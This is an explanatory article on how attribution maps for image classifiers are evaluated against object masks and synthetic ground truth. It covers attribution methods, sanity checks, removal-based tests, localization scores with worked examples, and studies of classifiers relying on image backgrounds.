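# Object masks and synthetic data as ground truth for pixel-level attributions

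## Attribution maps and the missing correct answer

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cow", "sheep" or "balloon". An attribution map is an array with one score per pixel, meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the network's output. People usually view it as a coloured overlay on the image, and many papers call it a saliency map or a heatmap. An attribution method is a procedure that produces the map from a network and an image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the maps' practical use. When a network predicts disease from X-rays, a doctor would want to know whether the prediction depends on a watermark in the picture.

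Checking an attribution map requires a ground truth, the map or region taken as the correct answer. Trained networks don't come with one, so researchers use substitutes. Some use the object mask, the set of pixels that people or a rendering program have marked as belonging to the labelled object. Others build an artificial task and place the relevant pixels themselves, so they know where those pixels are.

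### How the common methods work

Let f(x) be the network's score for one class on image x, and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. As an attribution, it fails where the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, has the same weakness.

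Integrated Gradients gets around it by picking a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the method recovers the full 0.993. SHAP also satisfies completeness but takes its rule from game theory. It credits each feature with the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. With d features there are 2^d possible subsets, so SHAP can only approximate the scores for inputs as large as images.

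Two methods alter the backward pass, the sweep from output to input that normally computes the gradient. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU, a common unit that passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, and continues layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total constant. LRP has several rules for this division, and they give different maps.

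Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that record where in the image various patterns occur. It weights each grid by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that grid, then adds the grids up, drops the negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why its maps are smooth blobs. Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. It covers a patch of the image with a neutral value, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this at other positions.

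### Why nobody can read the correct map off a network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to the network, we would not need to estimate it. Anyone with the trained network can inspect every weight and compute the output for any image, but there is no single right way to divide one output among thousands of pixels that act together.

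Two features are enough to show this. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second changes between the baseline and the input. Occlusion with zeros gives each feature 1, because setting either one to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. All three results are calculated correctly, but each compares the input with a different alternative, and the function does not determine which alternative a person should care about.

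Much the same happens with real networks. The survey reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of the problem is that people use maps to answer different questions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps of the same photograph. Fur texture may distinguish two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

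Bilodeau and colleagues proved part of this as a theorem. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, meaning that when features do not interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both of this kind. Two neural networks of ordinary complexity can receive the same attribution on an image yet respond in arbitrarily different ways when a feature changes near that image. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot, in general, do better than guess whether raising a feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output ignores the feature. This is a worst-case result over a class of networks, so it does not establish how often a given map misleads, although the paper also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. It proposes deciding exactly what you want to know about the network,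 then running the network many times on altered inputs to find out.

### Why a sensible-looking map proves little

People often judge maps by eye, for example by checking that the map traces a bird when the network predicts "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is weak evidence that a map works. They compared the output of several methods with that of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data, and found that the pictures looked strikingly alike.

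They then replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should change beyond recognition. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so their maps retain some of the image's structure, and the bird a viewer recognizes may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned.

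In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten digit still had positive scores across most of the digit.

### Three questions about a cow on grass

Calling an attribution map "right" can mean at least three things, and papers often merge them. For example, a network might label a photograph of a cow standing on grass as "cow".

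The outline of the cow is enough to check whether the map covers the object. A localization score is any number that measures how well a map agrees with a marked region. One of the simplest is the pointing game, which checks only whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls on the object.

One can also ask whether the map shows what the network relies on, a property called faithfulness. A network relies on a feature if its output depends on that feature, which one can test by changing the feature and observing the output.

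One can also ask whether the map shows which pixels are informative about the label "cow", meaning that they belong to features that correlate with it across the data.

Suppose that the cows in the training photographs nearly always stood in pasture, and that the network learned to label grass as "cow". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use the same example to argue that regions drawn by people cannot test whether an explanation is correct. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite earlier work in which strong classifiers failed to recognize a cow on a beach and reported a "herd of sheep" in a lush hilly landscape that contained none. In our example, the object region is the cow, but the network relies on the grass. Its score stays high if the cow is painted out and collapses if the grass under the cow is replaced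 with sand. The informative region includes both cow and grass, since each is associated with the label. A map that highlights only the grass would be perfectly faithful to the network but would get a terrible localization score.

Suppose a second network, trained on the same photographs, happens to use only the cow's head. Its faithful map differs from the first network's, even though the cow's outline and the statistics of the photographs are the same. Of the three questions, only the one about reliance concerns the network, and its answer cannot be inferred from the statistics. A network may ignore informative pixels because other pixels provide enough information, and it may use pixels that have no association with the label, known as suppressors, because they help cancel noise elsewhere in the image.

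### Tests that need no ground truth

Faithfulness is about what happens when the input changes, so the natural way to test it is to change the input. Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two standard tests. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability as they are removed. A good map makes the probability drop fast, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, and a larger area is better.

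The weak point is that a pixel can't be removed from an image file, only replaced, and the replacement may itself count as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore began insertion from a blurred canvas, but kept constant values for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, where the first steps use images far from the original.

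Hooker and colleagues showed how much this matters using ResNet-50, a standard classifier, which had an accuracy of 76.68% on the ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, accuracy rose to 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still in them, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images. A deletion test does not separate this kind of failure from the loss of pixels that mattered.

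They proposed retraining every time, and named the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes maps for the whole dataset, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. In 2018, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat chance.

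Retraining fixes the problem of unnatural inputs, but, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, the network being tested is no longer the one the map was supposed to explain, and the new network can learn from whatever information is left. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows how this affects the score. Its smallest example has two pixels, each set by a coin flip, and a label equal to the first pixel. The original map marks one pixel or the other depending on the network. Suppose every map is then replaced with one fixed map that always ranks the first pixel on top. The fixed map contains no information about the network, but it gets a better retraining score because deleting its top pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

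The effect also occurs outside toy cases. In 76 of 81 comparisons on three image datasets, applying a Gaussian blur to the map improved the ROAR result, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. The shape of the removed region seems to explain much of this. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with half the pixels removed at random still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. A retraining score therefore depends heavily on how much the remaining pixels reveal about the label, so it largely measures how informative features are, though it was meant to measure how much the network relies on them.

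The weight-scrambling test can show that a method's maps do not depend on the network, but as Arras and colleagues observe, passing it does not show that the map for any particular prediction is good.

### The two substitutes

These objections all arise because each test alters the images or the network, and so does not evaluate the original network on ordinary inputs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and Arras and colleagues both give this as a reason for wanting a known correct answer. With such an answer, a researcher can leave the trained network unchanged, give it images of the kind it was trained on, and compare the attribution map directly with the answer.

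Object masks are the easy way to get ground truth for attribution maps, because large photograph collections already come with outlines or boxes that people drew for other purposes. A mask shows where the object is. Using it to judge which pixels the network relies on requires assuming that, in a photo of a cow in a pasture, the network uses the cow and not the pasture. Nobody can guarantee that with real photographs.

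Synthetic data removes some of the guesswork because researchers control what the images contain. Yang and Kim paste objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes and can raise or lower the importance of these objects. Arras and colleagues render solid shapes on a plain grey surface and ask the network about one of them, so the background contains no relevant information. Hooker and colleagues also used synthetic data to check their own test. They made a dataset of 16 features, exactly 4 of them informative, and confirmed that when they removed the useless features first, accuracy held until they reached the informative ones. Building the data this way establishes where the information about the label is, but researchers still have to change those pixels and watch the output to find out whether a given network uses all, some or none of it.

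## How a map is scored against an object mask

Researchers use several localization scores to compare an attribution map with an object mask, and these scores can rank the same maps differently. In the formulas, aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, M is the set of pixels in the mask, and |M| is the number of pixels in M. The formulas assume that no aᵢ is negative.

### The four main scores

In the pointing game, an image counts as a hit if the highest pixel lies on the object, and otherwise as a miss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the test and computed the accuracy for each object category separately:

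accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

They then averaged over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. They also allowed a tolerance of 15 pixels around the object. To apply this tolerance, the code that Facebook released for the test draws a disc with a 15-pixel radius around the highest pixel and counts a hit if the disc touches the mask. Only the position of the highest pixel affects the score, so a map can score well whatever the rest of it looks like.

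Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the map first has to become a region. One picks a threshold and keeps the set T of pixels above it. Then

IoU = |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Marking exactly half of the object gives 0.5, and so does marking the whole object plus an equal area of background. To do well, a map has to fill the object and stop at its edge. Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may rely on only part of the object, in which case filling it is the wrong thing to do. In a common variant, researchers draw the tightest box around T, compare it with a box drawn by a person, and count a success if the IoU of the two boxes reaches 0.5.

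Relevance mass accuracy needs no threshold. It is the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask:

mass = Σ_{i in M} aᵢ / Σ_{all i} aᵢ

Arras and colleagues proposed this ratio under this name together with CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of rendered shapes. Other papers call it the energy-based pointing game, attribution localization or, with a slightly widened mask, the Weighting Game. A map scores well if little of its attribution falls outside the object, even if it doesn't cover the whole object. For example, a map with a single bright pixel on the object and zeros everywhere else gets a perfect 1.

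Relevance rank accuracy comes from the same paper and uses only the order of the pixels. Let K = |M|, and let P be the K pixels with the highest attribution. Then

rank = |P ∩ M| / |M|

A map reaches a rank accuracy of 1 only if every object pixel outranks every background pixel, so a perfect score requires the map to cover the whole object, even if only faintly. If T consists of the top K pixels, T is the same size as M, and a rank accuracy of r corresponds to an IoU of r / (2 − r).

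### Two maps of a 16-pixel image

Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels with an object of 4 pixels, and two maps whose attributions each add up to 1.

| | Object pixels | Background pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.40, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | three at 0.15, nine at 0.01 |
| Map B | 0.18, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | one at 0.21, eleven at 0.01 |

A 15-pixel tolerance would turn every map of such a tiny image into a hit, so the example does without one.

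| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Mass accuracy | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| IoU of the top 4 pixels | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Map A passes the pointing game because its highest pixel, at 0.40, is on the object. Map B fails because of one pixel, its highest, which is in the background at 0.21. The mass on the object is 0.40 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.46 for A and 0.68 for B. A's four highest pixels are the 0.40 pixel on the object and the three background pixels at 0.15, so one of four is correct, compared with three of four for B. For the IoU, A's top four pixels and the object have one pixel in common and cover seven in total, which gives 1/7. B's top four and the object have three in common and cover five in total, which gives 3/5.

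B clearly outlines the object better, but A is better for someone who only needs one location to look at.

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy agree here, but they can differ. Suppose the stray background pixel in map B had an attribution of 1.00 instead of 0.21. B's mass accuracy would fall from 0.68 to 0.38, but its rank accuracy would stay at 0.75 because the pixel was already at the top of the ranking. In practice, Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy, which they put down to a few extreme pixels outside the mask.

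### The first pointing game

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to test their own attribution method, Excitation Backprop. It starts with all the probability on the output unit for one class and passes it down the network. Each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to each one's activation times its connecting weight, and connections with negative weights carry none. The map shows how much probability arrives at each location.

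The contrastive version adds an imaginary output unit, such as "not elephant", whose weights are those of the real "elephant" unit with the signs flipped. It subtracts the "not elephant" map from the "elephant" map and sets negative values to zero, so whatever the two maps share cancels. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain "elephant" map also highlighted the zebra, and the elephant stood out more clearly in the contrastive map.

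The researchers scored maps against boxes on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), and against masks on 40,137 validation images from MS COCO, which has 80 object categories and often several in one image. They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, CNN-S, VGG16 and GoogleNet, and retrained only the output layer so that it could predict several categories at once. They gave the attribution method the correct category, so an image counted even if the network would not have recognized the object in it.

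Pointing is easy when the object fills the picture, and always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC07. The paper therefore also reports results on a "difficult" subset. For each category, this subset contains the images where objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

The table shows the results for GoogleNet. Deconvnet is closely related to Guided Backpropagation, and CAM preceded Grad-CAM. The last column comes from a separate ImageNet test of boxes derived from the maps. All values are percentages, and a lower box error is better.

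| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | Box error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 48.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

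The contrastive version scored highest in the pointing game on both collections with all three networks. With GoogleNet, it led by about ten points or more on the difficult subsets, where every image also contains another kind of object that could be confused with the right one. The same subtraction raised Deconvnet's score from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC07 images. It did not help CAM, because CAM's map for "not elephant" is the negative of its map for "elephant", so subtracting one from the other leaves the highest pixel where it was.

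### Why the best pointer drew bad boxes

The box test used about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with a label for its dominant object. The researchers thresholded each map at α times its mean, drew the tightest box around the remaining pixels, and counted an error if the IoU with the true box was below 0.5. They chose α for each method on separate images, trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5.

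Here the contrastive version got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, and only LRP did worse. The plain version had the lowest error, 38.7%, about the same as the 38.8% previously reported for Feedback, a method that used a modified network and 10 to 50 passes per map.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subtraction, which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object. That part is enough for the pointing game but often too small to give an accurate box. Suppose a map marks only a dog's head, and the box around the head covers a fifth of the dog's box. The highest pixel is on the dog, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.2, which counts as an error in the box test.

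The thresholds fit this explanation. The best α for the contrastive maps was 0, which keeps every pixel with positive attribution, and a higher threshold could only have made the boxes smaller. The subtraction probably also helped less on these images, because a photograph with one dominant object has fewer competing objects to suppress.

### Same peak, different mass

Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, proposed the mass score to replace the pointing game. They illustrated the problem with pointing using two maps from the same network and attribution method, one for "zebra" and one for "person". Both score 100% in the pointing game because their highest pixel is on the right object. The zebra map has 61.6% of its attribution inside the (slightly widened) mask, while the person map is spread over the whole photograph and has 14.7% inside. The paper also shows the opposite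 case, where maps for "horse" and "boat" score 0% at pointing because their peaks fall just outside the outline, although 64.6% and 52.6% of their attribution is inside.

These are hand-picked images, but the rankings of whole methods also change between the two scores. Raatikainen and Rahtu compared six methods on COCO using ResNet50. Guided Backpropagation came third on mass (24.5%) and last on pointing (25.9%). Grad-CAM tied for first on both, with 30.5% and 38.0%. Grad-CAM's mass score dropped to 11.9% when they kept only objects covering less than a tenth of the image, so an average mass score also depends on the size of the objects in the test set.

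Two methods also swap ranks between measures in work on video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored maps for a video classifier against boxes around hands and the objects they handle, in 300 clips. With a mid-sized network, MambaLRP, a version of LRP adapted to such classifiers, put its highest pixel inside a box in 90% of frames, compared with 81% for READ, the paper's own method. But READ put 86% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, compared with 81% for MambaLRP. The order was the same for the smaller and larger networks they tried. READ's maps are far more concentrated, with half of the attribution in under 3% of the map's cells, so a well-placed map puts little attribution outside the boxes.

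*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested attribution methods on 565 photographs with masks, using a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. A different method led on each of three scores. The paper's own method led on mass with 0.711. A variant that averages the maps of many transformed copies of the image led on the share of the top 1,000 pixels inside the mask, with 0.836. KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP by switching whole regions of similar colour on and off, led the pointing game with 0.961 but scored only 0.565 on mass.

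### Choices that move a score before any comparison

KernelSHAP's pointing result depends heavily on how ties are handled. It gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution, so a whole region shares the maximum. The formula in *Playing the Network Backward* counts a hit if any pixel of that region lies in the mask. When the paper instead drew one pixel at random from the region, KernelSHAP fell below the paper's averaged variant. Most papers have no reason to mention their rule for ties, since few methods produce ties on this scale.

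**Boxes or masks.** A box around a curved or thin object contains a lot of background. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared boxes with masks on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The masks covered 18% of the image on average and the boxes around them 59%. A map with the same attribution everywhere has a mass score equal to the fraction of the image that is marked, so replacing masks with boxes would raise the same map's average score from 0.18 to 0.59.

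Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks and scored pointing against the boxes and mass against the masks. Grad-CAM on the transformer Swin-B hit the box in 100% of images, but only 51% of its attribution was inside the mask. No combination they tested exceeded 60% on mass. They blame the boxes, which are so large that a compact map with its peak near the middle of the picture will almost always hit them. Box size probably explains much of the drop from 100% to 51%, but they changed the region and the score at the same time, so the drop mixes the two effects. A mass of 51% is also nearly three times what a uniform map would get.

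Zhang and colleagues added their 15-pixel margin out of fairness to CAM, whose maps were only 7 pixels along the shorter side before enlargement. Raatikainen and Rahtu widened the mask by about 4 pixels on each side because an object's edge may matter for recognizing it. These margins make little difference for large objects, but a 20-by-20-pixel object grows to nearly six times its area with a 15-pixel margin and roughly doubles with a 4-pixel one.

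**Thresholds.** A map's IoU depends heavily on the threshold. The mean attribution in maps A and B is 0.0625. With the mean as the threshold, A has an IoU of 0.14 and B has 0.80. At three times the mean, only the brightest pixel of each map remains, and the ranking reverses. A has 0.25 and B has 0, because B's brightest pixel is in the background. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each method. Trędowicz and colleagues always keep the top 25%, which treats all methods alike but caps the score. In their clips, a random map had 49% of its attribution inside the boxes, so the boxes must cover about half of the picture. A map whose top quarter lay entirely inside them would have an IoU of only about 0.5, and the best method scored 0.36.

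Gradient maps are grainy, and their highest pixel can be an isolated speck. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient, Deconvnet and LRP maps with a Gaussian filter whose width was 2% of the image's longer side (10 pixels for a 500-pixel side). This moves the peak to where many high pixels lie close together, and it slightly raised the accuracy of these methods. Blurring is more likely to lower a mass score, because it spreads attribution from the object across its edge.

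Many methods give negative attributions to pixels that count against the class. If the attributions on an object are all positive and add up to 3, and those on the background are all negative and add up to −1, the raw mass score is 3/2 = 1.5, but a share cannot exceed 1. Dropping the negative values gives 1, and taking absolute values gives 0.75. Trędowicz and colleagues drop them. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values, as does *Playing the Network Backward*. With absolute values, strong evidence against the class counts as a success if it lies on the object.

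Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep the signs and use the terms of medical testing. Positive attribution is a true positive in the right region and a false positive elsewhere, while negative attribution is a false negative in the right region and a true negative elsewhere. Precision, the true positives divided by all positives, is the mass score with negative values dropped. Other combinations give further scores, such as the share of attribution with the correct sign. They applied this to grids of photographs from different classes, where one can reasonably expect evidence against "cat" on a picture of a car. The full set of scores is only meaningful for methods that produce negative values, which in their comparison included Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP but not Grad-CAM.

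**Colour channels.** A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and most pixel-level methods return an attribution for each, which must be merged into one score. If a pixel has attributions of 3, −3 and 0, their sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the sum of squares is 18, so the merging rule can determine whether the pixel counts as irrelevant or highly important. Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value for gradient and Deconvnet maps, and found that the mean did worse.

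Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging and reported the best one for each method and score. The sum of squares tended to give the best mass accuracy, and the largest absolute value the best rank accuracy. Squaring gives high attributions more weight, which helps any map whose brightest pixels are on the object. Squaring every value in map A raises its mass accuracy from 0.46 to 0.70, while map B's rises only from 0.68 to 0.72. Their rank accuracies do not change, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order.

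**Scaling.** Researchers usually bring maps to a common range before scoring them. *Playing the Network Backward* divides each map by its highest value, which changes none of the four scores. Nishankar and colleagues use min-max scaling, which also subtracts the lowest value. On maps A and B, this would remove the 0.01 from the background and raise mass accuracy to 0.50 and 0.76. Min-max scaling helps most when a map has small positive values across the whole image.

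Scores depend on which images are included and how each method's settings are chosen. Zhang and colleagues included images that the network might have got wrong. Arras and colleagues used only questions that the network had answered correctly when they chose each method's settings. Nishankar and colleagues explain whatever class the network predicts, so after a wrong prediction they compare a map for the wrong class with the outline of the labelled object. *Playing the Network Backward* tried 2,021 configurations in total on 50 separate images and, for its main results, kept the one that localized best for each method. Every method got the same treatment, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are higher than a user with default settings should expect.

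### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

The pointing game is still used after a decade, now usually alongside the mass score. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, defines both with boxes and describes both as common. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) follows that practice for detectors and scores only objects that the detector found correctly. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses IoU as its main score and adds the mass score because the latter requires no threshold; the two scores followed the same trend in that paper.

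| Paper | Pointing | Mass | Other | Marked region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIM* (2025) | no | yes | | mask |
| *PhaseWin* (2025) | yes | yes | | box |
| *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) | yes | yes | top 1,000 pixels | mask |
| Nishankar and colleagues (2026) | yes | yes | | box for pointing, mask for mass |
| Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) | yes | yes | IoU of top 25% | box |
| *Angular Supervision* (2026) | no | yes | IoU | mask |

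None of the six uses rank accuracy as Arras and colleagues defined it. The closest is the top-1,000 score, which fixes the number of pixels instead of matching it to the object's size. In a 224 by 224 image, 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the total, so for most objects this test is much easier than rank accuracy. A perfect score is impossible if the object is smaller than 1,000 pixels.

*AIM* (2025) uses the mass score to measure how well a network localizes objects. It computes the score on Hard-ImageNet, a set of 750 test photographs in 15 classes used to check whether networks classify for the right reasons. *AIM* counts a low score against the network, whereas the other papers that compare attribution methods count it against the method that made the map. *AIM*'s interpretation assumes that the map is accurate, because a low score could be the fault of either the network or the map.

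## When the network uses the background or only part of the object

Papers seldom spell out the argument for scoring an attribution map against an object mask. The argument is that an accurate network recognizes a label by the object it names, so a correct map covers that object.

The first premise holds for most photograph collections, because people chose the labels to name what they saw. The second is an empirical claim about one trained network, and it may be false of another network that is equally accurate. High test accuracy cannot establish it, because test photographs usually come from the same sources as the training photographs, so the same context predicts the label in both. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that detects baseball bats. It might recognize the bat itself, or infer it from a hitter and a glove,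 in which case the correct map would mark the hitter and the glove but not the bat. It might also rely on the glove when there is a hitter and on the bat otherwise, so the correct map would depend on whether the photograph contains a hitter.

### Four combinations of network and map

In a simplified version of the example of the cow in the pasture, the network uses either the cow or the grass, and the map marks one or the other.

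| | Map marks the cow | Map marks the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the cow | correct map, high mask score | wrong map, low mask score |
| Network uses the grass | wrong map, high mask score | correct map, low mask score |

The score takes no account of the network, so it is the same for both entries in a column.

Suppose a network uses the cow in 70 of 100 photographs and the grass in the other 30. An attribution method that always identifies what the network used scores 70% in the pointing game, while one that ignores the network and finds the most prominent animal scores 100%.

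*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) shows attribution maps from several methods for the same network and the same photograph of a boat. Grad-CAM put all of its attribution on the water. iGOS++, which searches for the regions that preserve the network's prediction, marked mostly the boat. A mask score would favour iGOS++ regardless of which part of the image the network had used. To find out which map was closer to the truth, one would have to change the water and the boat separately and observe the network's output.

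A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons people draw attribution maps. Kim and colleagues' central complaint is that mask scores become unreliable when a network departs from human expectations, which is when a user most needs the map. In a photograph of a train, all the methods Stalder and colleagues compared marked the tracks as well as the train, and their paper presents this as a bias that their method can help people detect. But they also score the methods against object masks, where any attribution on the tracks counts as an error.

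### How much classifiers rely on the background

The importance of the lower row of the table depends on how often networks use context. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class, and made altered versions of each photograph. In one version they covered the object's bounding box with a strip of the surrounding background. In others they cut out the object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a class chosen at random.

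Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy by themselves. The two pasted versions should therefore be compared with each other, because both have these flaws but they differ in whether the background fits the label. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks in percent. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
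|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the two pasted versions | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but the wrong background lowers the accuracy of one by more than twice as many points as the other. Across all the networks, the loss from the wrong background was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the ImageNet networks relied less on the background because they were trained on finer classes or more images, and found that neither explained much of the difference.

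For about 35% of the test photographs, a network trained on the ordinary nine-class images classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. They say the network requires the background for these images. That is probably somewhat too strong, since a random background can mislead the network as well as remove useful information, and the pasting itself does some damage. When they chose backgrounds to do as much harm as possible, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background led a network to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

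Networks trained only on backgrounds reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy on the original photographs. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but not that an ordinary network relies on them. Some of that information also comes from how the images were made, because the covered box remains visible and its size hints at the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects still reached about 23% on the background-only images, even though it had never seen a real background.

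Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, used noise instead of pasting. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid workers to outline the objects and 18 kinds of attribute, such as wings and wheels. They then added random noise to the object or to the background and compared the accuracies. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

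RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has a mean accuracy ā of 0.7 and an RFS of 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so RFS can be compared across networks that differ in their overall robustness to noise. RFS ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when background noise reduces accuracy more than object noise does.

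The researchers ran seven noise levels with ten trials each on about 5,000 test images. On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, so the second premise of the mask argument is often roughly right. It failed most for particular classes. For ships and birds, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object did, and the Grad-CAM maps that overlapped least with the object highlighted water for ships and branches for birds. ResNets trained on images altered to fool them had much lower RFS than ordinary ResNets. Vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger, whereas ResNets hardly changed.

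Moayeri and colleagues then used IoU to score Grad-CAM maps of the same networks against the object masks. The average scores were similar across networks despite the large differences in RFS. The networks that depended more on the background should have scored clearly lower, so either the Grad-CAM maps did not reflect that dependence or IoU did not measure it. The masks alone are not enough to determine which.

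All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so their figures don't show how much current networks use the background. Researchers still run this type of experiment, though. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise whose coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones. Using several backgrounds is a useful precaution because any single background may itself count as evidence for some class.

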